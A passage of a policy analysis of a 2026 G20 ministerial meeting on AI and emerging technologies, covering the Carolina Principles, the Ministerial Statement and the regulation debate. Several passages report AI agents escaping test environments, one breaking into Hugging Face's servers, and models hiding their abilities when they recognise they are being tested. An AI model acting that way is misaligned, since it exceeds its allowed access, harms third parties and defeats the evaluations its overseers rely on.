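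If South Africa was the only member missing, 20 members remained, made up of 18 countries and two unions. Lutnick may have had that total in mind and called them all countries. Or he may have been thinking of the group's name, since he had told a reporter the day before that "the top 20 countries of the world" were in Chapel Hill. Either way, his statement was not evidence that South Africa had agreed to anything. The consensus covered the members that the United States had allowed to take part. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat, so its absence left the African Union as the continent's only member.

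The count is also uncertain because it is unclear whether a Polish minister came to Chapel Hill. The United States had invited Poland to take part in the year's meetings as a guest.

Reporters identified only some of the delegations:

- **China** sent Yin Hejun.
- **Japan** sent its industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).
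- **The EU**'s most senior known representative was Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty. She gave Bloomberg an interview after the meeting.
- **Turkey** sent officials who met Lutnick on the first day.
- **Canada** planned to send officials. A government spokesperson said beforehand that they would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".
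- **Germany, France, India and South Korea** were on Hürriyet Daily News' list of countries whose ministers would attend, published as the meeting began.

The Star reported that Russia also endorsed the Principles, but did not say who represented it. Most of the remaining delegations are harder to trace, so the claim that every participating member accepted the texts rests mainly on the hosts' announcement and the ministers' wording. That claim is fairly safe because a government that refused would have had good reason to say so publicly.

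A handful of protesters gathered outside. One of them, John Montavon from North Carolina, objected to Elon Musk's support for data centres, saying their demand for power would warm the planet.

### Two hosts and two programmes

Technology executives had an unusually large role for a meeting of ministers. The Commerce Department and OSTP hosted it jointly, each running one day. Kratsios led the first day, and all of that day's outside speakers in the table below appeared by video. Lutnick led the second and interviewed his guests in person.

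| Speaker | Affiliation | Day | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 1 September | video |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | 1 September | video |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 1 September | video |
| David Sacks | outside adviser to Trump on AI | 1 September | video |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 2 September | in person |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 2 September | in person |
| Tom Brown | Anthropic | 2 September | in person |
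| Alex Karp | Palantir | 2 September | in person |

Zuckerberg had replaced Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, as a speaker shortly before the meeting, and Google had confirmed only on 31 August that Hassabis would speak. Every speaker except Sacks represented a company that builds AI models, makes the chips for them or sells software that uses them. Most favoured light regulation, although Hassabis asked the governments to set up safety tests.

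Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, published during the meeting, interpreted the split programme as a sign that Commerce and OSTP were competing for influence over the administration's AI policy. It also reported that important decisions about domestic regulation were still open. Commerce had more formal power because it includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. OSTP advises the president and has no comparable regulatory authority. A source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed OSTP as a shop of "thinkers".

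All the speakers on Kratsios's day appeared by video. "I tried to bring deeply interesting people, but only in person," Lutnick said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*. "Everybody offers to come on video. But come on!" He added that it was "OK" if people were not willing to get on a plane.

The two camps disagreed about why Musk was a virtual speaker. One source told Axios that he would have travelled to Chapel Hill if the two offices had coordinated better. Another said that he had been confirmed as a virtual speaker for three weeks and that his team had consistently preferred video. Singh and Rozen's report of 27 August partly supports the second account, since a spokesperson for Kratsios was already saying that Musk would speak by video. It does not show whether he might have come if asked earlier.

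They also seem not to have coordinated over data centres, which had become a contentious issue before the November midterm elections. On 31 August, Trump had said opponents of data centres would end up "backwards and poor". One source said officials then planned to avoid the subject at the meeting, partly because Chinese representatives would be in the audience. Kratsios raised it anyway in his conversation with Musk. He later told reporters that data centres were a "community decision" and could benefit an area if the companies supplied their own power.

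A White House spokesperson called the account of a rift "fake news" and said Commerce and OSTP were "jointly leading a productive and successful" meeting. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." The claims about motives and missed coordination come from anonymous sources, some of whom probably favoured one side in the dispute, so they deserve some caution. The divided programme and Lutnick's remarks about video guests are on the record. They show that the hosts ran the event differently, but not that the hosts disagreed about what to ask of other governments.

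There is also no sign that the rivalry affected the agreement. The working group had settled the Principles before the executives spoke, and both offices supported the result, though they emphasised different parts of it. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Lutnick praised the Statement for encouraging investment, domestic manufacturing and the protection of intellectual property, all subjects close to his department's work. Kratsios praised the "flexible policy frameworks" in the Carolina Principles.

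## What the agreed text says

The G20 ministers' four-page Carolina Principles do not mention artificial intelligence. They cover "emerging technologies" in general, so a government could apply them to delivery drones or fusion reactors as readily as to chatbots. The seven-page G20 Ministerial Statement mentions AI in every part except the first, which summarises the Principles.

The wording is general because, in Kratsios's view, technologies share "common features of the innovation lifecycle", as IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes him saying at the closing press conference. For each technology, governments have to attract investment, tell companies which rules apply and persuade the public to trust the result. The Principles set out 24 numbered aims that follow a technology through discovery, commercialisation and adoption. Each part opens with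 "We aim to", which commits a government to less than "we will" would.

### Research money and routes to market

Part I has seven aims, nearly all about research. Governments would simplify grant applications, consult companies and universities about priorities, and fund basic research in ways that attract private investors. They would also preserve and share the results of abandoned projects so that other researchers don't repeat the same failures. The ministers set no funding amounts or dates for any of these aims.

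The eight aims of Part II are about getting an invention from the laboratory to its first customers. Some involve governments spending public money, either by paying for results instead of effort, as with a prize, or by buying new products early to give them a market. Others involve relaxing rules, and these are the first aims in the Principles to touch on regulation.

Under the first aim of Part II (II.1), governments would offer regulatory sandboxes and "experimental exemptions" from particular rules. The ministers limited the exemptions to supervised settings with risk management, where appropriate and only as far as the law already permits. For example, a health authority could waive some paperwork for three hospitals trying out software that reads chest scans, but only if it already had the legal power to do so.

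II.3 adds support for testing in real conditions when existing procedures cannot establish whether a technology is feasible or how well it performs. It also encourages the early use of voluntary, industry-led standards. For the scan reader, manufacturers might write an accuracy standard that hospitals could use before any official one exists.

Under II.4, governments would use data from sandboxes and trials to inform the "revision or development" of regulations. This matters to governments that want stronger rules, because a sandbox can lead to a stricter rule as well as a looser one. If the scan reader missed many tumours on images from older machines, the authority could cite the trial when it required every manufacturer to test on older machines.

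Under II.5, governments would speed up permits for pilot projects, on the grounds that supervised environments carry lower risk. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital trial in which a radiologist also reads every scan, but the ministers offered no evidence that it holds for all technologies.

### The clauses on regulation

Part III, on adoption, contains most of what the ministers agreed about regulation, and its aims roughly form a procedure. A government facing a new technology would start with its existing rules for each field (III.1). If those rules left a problem unsolved, it would write a new rule for that problem (III.2). It would tell companies clearly which rules apply (III.3), revise old rules as evidence came in (III.5) and consider the downsides of delay in its decisions (III.6).

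The ministers justified III.1 on the grounds that existing authorities have expertise and enforcement tools and understand risks in context. This makes sense for the scan reader, because a medical regulator knows what a missed tumour means for a patient and can often already recall a faulty product. But III.1 is about rules on the *use* of a technology. A frontier model has no single use, so the clause is little help to a government worried about the model itself.

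III.2 is the closest the ministers came to restraining new law. New rules would deal with "novel considerations" that current law "cannot adequately address", and would not repeat existing protections. How much this restrains governments depends largely on how they read "adequately". For example, if a patient can sue over a missed tumour but cannot find out how the software failed, a government could call current law inadequate and require the manufacturer to keep records.

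The Ministerial Statement omits this word. Its summary of the Principles would limit new regulation to matters that existing frameworks "cannot address". That is a stricter test, because the patient's right to sue does address the problem to some extent. The full Principles are probably the better guide to what governments accepted, because the Statement only paraphrases them. Under either wording, each government judges for itself whether its law has a gap.

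III.3 combines two aims that can conflict. Governments would give regulators flexibility where existing rules "do not fit neatly", but regulators would then keep the procedures they chose stable and predictable. Companies want stability because they plan products years ahead. Yet AI models change within months, and under III.5 governments would update requirements that no longer suit the technology in use. The ministers did not say how long regulators should keep a rule before reopening it.

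III.5 was probably meant mainly to loosen rules. The Statement warns that "outdated or inflexible" approaches can restrict innovation, and has no matching warning about rules that are too weak. But III.5 could also support stricter rules, because it allows for revision when "evolving technical capabilities" show that a requirement is poorly calibrated. A rule written for a chatbot that answers questions may be too lax for one that can operate a company's computers.

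Under III.6, governments would consider the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits that people lose while they wait. Suppose the scan reader would catch 200 tumours a year that radiologists miss, and a review takes six months. About 100 patients would miss an early diagnosis during the review. The wait would be worthwhile if the review found a fault that would have led to more than 100 missed tumours, but the authority cannot know that until the review is finished. The clause gives companies a reasonable argument against slow procedures, but governments would consider delay "among other factors", with no weight specified. There is no clause under which they would also consider the harm from adopting a technology too early.

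III.4 favours standards that set a result and leave the method to the company. For example, a regulator might cap the share of tumours that tumour-detection software may miss without prescribing how it should work. This approach suits products whose performance people can measure. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, because a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. The remaining aims of Part III cover infrastructure, digital literacy and voluntary international cooperation.

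### The six parts of the Ministerial Statement

The Statement summarises the Principles and acknowledges the G20's 2019 AI principles in half a sentence. Its second part covers AI in public services. Governments would run pilot projects in fields such as health care and education, choose measures of success for each, and use the results to decide whether to expand them. The conditions for doing this well include privacy, good data and "transparent institutional accountability". This passage is among the more practical in the two texts, and it covers only AI that governments themselves use.

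#### Workers and the Compact

The third part, on skills, refers to two other documents, the AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact. In the nine Objectives, the G20 (2026) ministers said they would seek to expand apprenticeships, employer-paid training and AI education for students and teachers. Some training programmes "may be tied to hiring commitments". Governments would also work with companies to promote clear communication about how employers use AI in the workplace.

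The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a one-page form for companies, universities and research institutions, with a blank line for the signatory's name. Signatories pledge to put workers "at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and to invest voluntarily in training. The form has no space for an amount or a deadline, and signatories do not have to report what they do. It says that AI "may contribute to evolving labor demands" but does not mention job losses, and it does not bar signatories from replacing staff with software.

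On regulation, signatories of the Compact also endorse "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment", a phrase in its first paragraph that is nearly the same as the wording the G7 had adopted in Montréal. The Statement uses this wording too, but qualifies it with "where appropriate". The Carolina Principles never use the term "risk-based", although MeriTalk, an American trade publication, described them as favouring risk-based regulation.

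#### Copyright

The fourth part deals with AI developers' use of books, news articles and pictures to train their models, often without asking the owners. Several disputes over this practice have reached the courts. In Chapel Hill, Lutnick urged governments to allow such training, according to CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026). He did not explain how, CTV News reported. On the same day, the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the *New York Times* and other newspapers. The department argued that AI training generally counts as fair use, an American doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent.

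Lutnick presented this as a matter of balance. According to IANS's *US Commerce Secy Lutnick urges AI-IP balance at G20* (2026), he told delegates that protecting intellectual property while promoting AI was "the tricky part", and that countries that failed to protect innovators, including foreign ones, could lose investment. But in another passage of his speech, published by the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), he came closer to arguing that governments should give way, saying they should embrace the next innovators "because you'll never be able to stop it".

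The ministers did not endorse his position. They wrote that both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright have helped to balance the interests of creators and innovators in some members' jurisdictions. This reads like a compromise between governments that want consent and governments that want exceptions. The ministers left each member's "established legal processes" to resolve how these doctrines apply to AI. An American court can therefore find that training on a novel is fair use while another country requires the novelist's permission, and both will be consistent with the Statement. The ministers also supported "fair and appropriate remuneration" but did not say who should pay whom.

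#### Consumers, standards and supply chains

In the fifth part, on technical standards, the ministers hoped that AI could compare standards between countries and reduce duplicate testing. They then affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition.

Opponents of approval before release could cite this sentence, since an authority that blocks a model takes a choice away from consumers. But the sentence is about which models meet people's needs, and a model that suits its buyers can still harm others, such as a company that never bought the model but whose network an AI agent breaks into. The previous sentence also gives standards a role alongside competition in making models secure and trustworthy.

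The ministers also encouraged all members to promote access to "secure and trustworthy" models. Access was in dispute at the time. The United States had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and in the week of the meeting a social media account linked to Chinese state television complained that Anthropic was keeping its most powerful models from China, as The Star reported. China can cite the word "access" to support its complaint, and the United States can reply that the access has to be secure.

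In the last part, on supply chains, the ministers sought to diversify production and remove "unnecessary" barriers to trade. Their examples include slow permits, forced technology transfers and laws that require companies to store data inside a country. A government that wants to keep such a law can argue that it is necessary.

### The request and the text compared

Before the meeting, American officials called for no new regulators and for joint testing with companies. According to 李, in *马斯克、黄仁勋、奥特曼将齐聚G20，美国拟推动AI监管“松绑”*, a Bloomberg report of 27 August listed different rules for different industries as a third core point of the Carolina Principles. Rozen (2026) wrote that Washington would also press members to avoid new rules for AI. Speakers at the meeting made further requests on approval before release and on copyright.

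| American request | Adopted wording |
|---|---|
| No new bodies to oversee AI | No such clause |
| Rules made sector by sector | Apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" (III.1) |
| New regulation reserved for novel problems | "Focus any new regulation on novel considerations" (III.2) |
| No new rules for AI | No such clause; new rules should fill gaps (III.2) |
| Joint testing by governments and companies | Support for sandboxes, test facilities and industry-led standards (II.3) |
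| No general system of approval before release | No such clause; faster approvals for pilot projects (II.5) |
| Investment in basic research | Included (I.1) |
| Freedom to train AI on copyrighted work | Each member's legal processes decide (Statement, fourth part) |

The United States did best on sector rules and research, which few governments had reason to oppose. It also got nearly what it asked for on novel problems. Kratsios's prepared speech used the verb "reserve" for limiting new regulation to these problems, which would rule it out elsewhere. The agreed text says "focus" instead, which leaves slightly more room for other new regulation. The text omits the US requests that would have ruled something out altogether.

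Neither the Principles nor the Statement contains a clause against creating new regulators, although several news reports said that the G20 had agreed to avoid them. The Star wrote that the Principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) made the same claim in its headline, but the article itself referred more cautiously to a reluctance to build new institutions. The word "regulators" appears once in the two texts, in III.3, under which governments would consult regulators and give them more flexibility.

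The mistake may have come from the briefings. The Star's article, which Bloomberg wrote after the ministers adopted the text, lists much the same points as Bloomberg's report from before the meeting, so reporters may have reused the earlier description.

Other descriptions also went beyond the text. CTV News, citing the joint statement, reported that G20 nations would aim to avoid writing regulations specifically for AI. The Statement says only that new regulation should concentrate on novel matters, which could include a novel feature of AI. TechRepublic wrote that the Principles favour rules for demonstrated harms over rules for hypothetical ones, but neither document contains the word "harm". The advice to "regulate practical and actual harm" came from Huang, speaking to reporters, and seems to have been attributed to the agreement.

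In defense of these reports, the Principles do make a new regulator somewhat harder to justify, though only indirectly. III.1 relies on the expertise of existing authorities, so a government that followed it closely would seldom need a new one. An opposition politician could also fairly use III.2 to argue that a new AI agency would duplicate the work of existing bodies. But III.2 is about duplicate protections, and a country can create an agency to enforce rules that don't duplicate existing ones.

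The text treats approval before release similarly. The United States had warned that an "FDA for AI" would delay new products, IANS reported, and the ministers partly addressed that concern by agreeing to weigh the drawbacks of delay. They did not object to approval itself, and II.5 would make existing approval processes faster for pilot projects.

### What the qualifiers do

"Where appropriate" occurs four times in the Carolina Principles, including in III.1. A government that considers its sector rules unsuitable for AI can therefore write a horizontal AI law and say it is following the Principles. The ministers also asked members to apply the whole document "in a flexible manner", with regard to their own laws and circumstances. Kratsios presented this flexibility as a strength and said the Principles could work "within any legal system", according to IANS.

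The ministers used "trustworthy" a dozen times across the two texts but never defined it. A government that favours regulation might call a product trustworthy if an independent body has tested it. The United States says trust matters chiefly because people will not buy or use technology without it. Both readings fit the wording, and a government could use either to defend its policy.

The ministers also promised to respect "fundamental freedoms" but did not mention human rights, which the 2019 principles had included. The Carolina Principles uphold "members' commitments" to these freedoms, so each country has promised only what it had already accepted. One government could cite the phrase to justify acting against discriminatory software, while another could cite it to oppose a rule on what chatbots may say, on the grounds that the rule restricts free speech.

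The ministers use firmer language on national sovereignty than in the numbered aims of the Carolina Principles. The aims are all introduced by the words "We aim to", but on sovereignty the ministers "call on members to develop their own policies", while allowing for international discussions. Kratsios had argued for this in New Delhi, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

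The sovereignty clause also protects governments from US pressure. The United States has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax its digital laws, according to The Star. European officials can now answer that the United States called on every member to make its own policies.

The Principles contain so many qualifiers that it is hard to think of an AI law that would plainly contradict them. A government might come close if it copied its existing product rules into an AI statute without giving a reason, but even then it could appeal to national circumstances. The Principles do make existing law the starting point for debate, so anyone proposing a new rule has to point to a gap in it. This favours the American position when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, but it would not stop a government that had already decided to legislate.

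### What the ministers left out

The two texts do not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. They contain no plan for testing the most capable models before release or for reporting accidents. The testing in the Carolina Principles is meant to establish whether a technology works. The word "safety" appears once in the two documents, in the Statement's list of kinds of data that AI could help compare. Two years earlier, in Brazil, the G20's digital ministers had reaffirmed "the importance of building safety, resilience, security and trust" (G20, 2024).

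The general wording of the Principles partly explains this. They have to suit both drones and chatbots, so they do not discuss the dangers of one kind of AI model. That explanation does not apply to the Statement, which is mostly about AI. The closest it comes to the subject is a line encouraging members to "advance measurement science for AI", which could cover research into testing models for dangerous abilities.

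The United States was still dealing with frontier safety at home, directly with the companies. According to Axios (2026), Altman confirmed during the week of the meeting that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under a voluntary process, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework for it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six American companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls at the end of September. Washington may have preferred not to discuss frontier safety in a forum that includes China.

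Other governments may have wanted more. Virkkunen told Bloomberg after the meeting that countries should work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she added. The ministers said nothing against testing frontier models or requiring developers to report accidents, so governments remain free to do both.

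Both texts also omit inequality and gender, which the 2019 principles named, and climate change, another subject of earlier G20 work. The ministers instead wrote repeatedly of benefits for "all our peoples".

### A biased hiring tool

An employer receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and uses software to choose whom to interview. The two groups are equally qualified. The software, which learned from the company's past hiring, selects 100 men and 50 women.

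Under III.1, the case belongs to whichever authority already enforces employment or equality law. Its investigators know how to judge whether a job requirement is genuine, and they may be able to demand the employer's records. They do not need AI expertise to see that men were twice as likely to get an interview.

III.2 then concerns gaps in existing law. Many countries already forbid sex discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or software makes the selection, so an AI law with the same ban would duplicate an existing protection. However, a rejected woman may not know that software scored her application, and she is unlikely to know how it scored anyone else's. A government could reasonably call this a gap and require employers to tell applicants about the software and keep its scores.

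There may also be a gap in who bears responsibility. If the vendor has sold the same program to 300 employers, an authority that investigates them one at a time could take years to deal with a single fault. Requiring the vendor to test for bias before selling the program would be quicker. III.2 does not settle whether that requirement would add a new protection or duplicate an existing one.

To satisfy III.3, the authority would publish guidance on how to test hiring software and what difference in selection rates would prompt an investigation. It would then keep the guidance unchanged long enough for employers and vendors to rely on it. Existing law can handle most of this case, and applying the Principles leads to a sensible result.

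### An agent that breaks into another company

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that acts with little human supervision. Staff believe the agent is confined to a closed network, but while working on its task, it finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's servers. The hack of Hugging Face, which Rozen attributes to a rogue OpenAI agent, was an incident of this kind.

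III.1 gives a government little basis for acting. No sector authority is obviously in charge, because the developer is not running a bank or a hospital. The clause is also about the use of a technology, and this agent has no users yet. Laws against breaking into computers often depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at the developer intended a break-in. The victim could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer's precautions fell below a reasonable standard, and courts have had little chance to decide what that standard is for AI agents.

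The case for a new rule under III.2 is therefore much stronger than for the hiring tool. A government could require developers to isolate agents during tests, warn the victim promptly and report the incident to an authority. Such a rule would be consistent with Huang's advice to regulate only actual harm, since the break-in has already happened. An opponent could still say that the threat of a lawsuit makes developers careful enough and that judges will eventually work out the standard. That argument is weaker if the victim never discovers who broke in, or if the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

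The incident also casts doubt on the reasoning behind II.5, that supervised environments carry lower risk. Supervision reduces risk only if the supervisors can contain the system, and in this case the test itself caused the harm. This was the developer's own test, however, and a good sandbox run by a public authority might have contained the agent.

III.3 would let regulators choose a procedure where existing rules fit badly, but here a government would first have to decide which regulator should handle the case. It could extend the powers of its cybersecurity agency, give the job to its data protection authority, or create a body to oversee AI developers. The ministers offered no guidance on this choice, so a member could create a new AI regulator after such an incident without breaching the Carolina Principles, even though this would go against what Washington had asked for.

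## The argument over new regulators and approval before release

The ministers in Chapel Hill left members free to create AI regulators and to require approval before release. Among those who addressed the ministers, David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued against various restrictions, while Demis Hassabis asked for safety tests. People in this debate tend to conflate three decisions that a government can make separately: whether to write new rules for AI, whether to create a new regulator, and whether to require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

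### The case for few new rules

Sacks gave the fullest argument. He was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He started with the laws that already apply to AI, including those on fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright infringement and non-consensual imagery, IANS reported. A swindler who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account commits fraud even if no statute mentions AI. Sacks thought governments that wanted to go further should build on their existing laws and agencies, and that antitrust law could deal with an AI monopoly or duopoly.

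He objected most to the "so-called FDA for AI", a general approval authority for AI products. He said new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies introduce new models every two months. He predicted that the authority would become "like a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues.

Sacks also worried about newcomers. He credited Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation" and doubted that the young founders who started Google and Meta in modest settings could have got through a "bureaucratic maze" in Washington. A large company can hire specialists to handle an approval process, so the process burdens it less than it burdens a start-up and may even protect it from competition.

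Sacks preferred to regulate products once they had succeeded and people understood their effects better. This is probably the strongest part of his case. Nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so an authority that reviewed one before release would have to guess at many of the harms. It would also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would see the damage if it approved a bad model but not the lost benefits if it blocked a good one.

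Musk put a similar view more bluntly when Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should do. "New things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal," he said, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Making products legal by default means that a government has to show why a company should not sell one, rather than the company having to show why it should. Musk added that in the EU things were "generally default illegal". That exaggerates how the EU treats AI, because the AI Act bans a short list of uses and lets the developers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. In the United States, software that reads chest scans normally needs FDA clearance, which is closer to "default illegal".

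Zuckerberg told the ministers that countries should not restrict open-weight models. He has a good case, and part of it comes from scientists who also worry about these models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that developers in poorer countries have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and to read medical images at the point of care. Outsiders can also inspect such a model, and its producer cannot cut off access. That matters to any government that saw the United States bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June.

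Open access can also help people who defend computer networks. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued this in July after an OpenAI agent broke into his company's systems. He said AI safety would come from working in the open, "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The case for more oversight

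Hassabis called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems, Rozen and Whittington reported. In July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he had proposed a US standards body to run such tests, and he expected most of its money to come from the industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.

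Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The plan could cover open-weight and foreign models, but it would exempt anything below the frontier, including most models from start-ups and universities. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

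Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for binding regulation by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. Their companies would be among those facing the strictest review.

Their main argument is that AI is advancing faster than anyone can assess it. The UN panel, a group of 40 scientists and other experts, reached the same conclusion in July. It reasoned that companies largely design their own safety evaluations and that government experts mostly see only the test data developers choose to share. The panel noted that AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment used in the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

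Sacks had cited medicines and aircraft as a warning, while the panel cited them to point out a gap. But the panel was asking for independent tests, which need not determine whether a company may sell its product. The panel did not recommend policies, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported.

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created, gave a more specific warning. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, when they were about to meet in Asheville, in the same state as the Chapel Hill meeting and at almost the same time. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the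 financial system.

Bailey was worried that banks have to repair their systems faster as frontier models find more software flaws, and that hurried repairs can cause failures if banks' testing and recovery procedures do not keep up. Many banks also depend on the same few technology companies, so a fault or an attack at one supplier can affect them all. He acknowledged that frontier AI could strengthen cyber defence too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

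Bailey asked authorities to make supporting "safe and responsible model release and deployment" a priority. He observed that many jurisdictions had no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying advanced models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). He did not call for a new regulator or an approval system. Still, his request reached one group of G20 ministers in the same week that another group adopted a text that does not mention frontier models.

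The Hugging Face incident made these warnings more concrete. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model got out of its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI had paused that model.

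### Do governments need new rules?

The existing laws Sacks lists cover many ordinary harms, such as fraud using a cloned voice or an employer's software rejecting women. They fit the Hugging Face breach less well, because the damage came from a developer's test rather than a product on sale.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified conditions that favour relying on the threat of lawsuits and conditions that favour regulation. Liability works well when a company knows more about its risks than an authority does, since the company can then choose the cheapest effective precautions. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The company then takes too little care because it doesn't expect to bear the full cost of an accident.

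AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, which supports Sacks's position. The other two conditions favour regulating the worst cases, such as an attack that spreads through a shared supplier to dozens of banks. On this analysis, a government could reasonably leave harms such as a missed tumour to the courts and still write rules about models that can break into computer networks.

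Sacks defended liability again on 13 September, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI talked about slowing frontier AI development. He told them to go ahead, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He wrote that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to create it. In a CBS News interview for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic".

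Relying on liability can require new legislation, as it did in the EU. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a company can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. A patient suing over the scan reader would then have to prove the defect and the injury, but not that the company was careless. The audits and disclosures that Sacks was willing to consider can also need legislation, since a company that doesn't want to publish its test results will usually do so only if the law requires it.

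The two camps are closer on new rules than they sound in their speeches. Virkkunen, of the European Commission, told Axios that she did not see the difference as "so like black and white". In her view, American safeguards often come from court cases but address very similar concerns.

The best-known evidence that technology rules can suppress innovation comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how developers enter the market and how people choose apps, it also estimated that in the long run the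 law reduced the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third.

These large effects support Sacks's concern about products that never appear. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so when they try fewer ideas, some of the missing ones would have been hits. But the estimates depend heavily on timing, and other changes in the app store during those years may explain part of the decline. The researchers also did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

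The result applies better to small AI companies than to frontier developers. A single programmer can write an app for a few thousand dollars, so a modest legal bill may stop the project. If a new AI rule cost each company $1 million, it might put a small firm with a scan reader out of business, but it would add only 0.1 percent to a $1 billion budget for training a frontier model. The study therefore gives fairly strong reason to worry about horizontal laws that cover small firms, but only weak reason to worry about rules that apply only at the frontier.

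Evidence for the benefits of AI rules is weaker. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. It found that their real-world effects are rarely measured and called the evidence of their effectiveness "thin". One reason is that researchers can't count the accidents a rule prevents the way they can count the apps that leave a store. Supporters of new rules therefore rely more on arguments about risk than on evidence that existing rules work.

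### Would existing regulators be able to do the job?

Sacks's advice to use existing agencies makes sense if those agencies can carry it out, and they often can for products with a specific use. The UN panel argued that evaluators should examine the whole system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and not just the model. A medical regulator is well placed to do that for the scan reader.

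According to the panel, however, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the underlying frontier models. That finding is about governments as a whole, so a particular drug or banking regulator might still have the necessary staff, though that would be surprising if the rest of its government did not.

Bailey's letter better shows how a sector regulator sees the problem. Financial authorities are among the more powerful and expert regulators in most countries. They can order a bank to strengthen its defences, but they generally cannot tell an AI developer how to release a model. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", and Bailey addressed his request about model releases to authorities in general. He also warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted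 in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*), so even a country with capable regulators would depend partly on other countries.

Even specialists find frontier models hard to test. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or it may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Many older tests are now so easy that they no longer separate capable models from more capable ones. Some of the more promising methods look inside the model for signs of dishonesty, but outside evaluators can use them on a private model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Without a legal right to that access, even a regulator with excellent staff would have to accept what the company offered.

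These difficulties are a reason to concentrate the work in one place. If the authorities for banking, energy and health each tested the same model for its ability to break into networks, they would need three teams of scarce specialists to answer one question. A government can put a shared team inside an existing department, as the United States did with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rather than create a new regulator. Sector regulators could use the team's results to set their own rules. There is therefore a strong case for pooling expertise, but whether a country also needs a separate AI agency that can make rules and impose fines depends more on how well its existing institutions work together.

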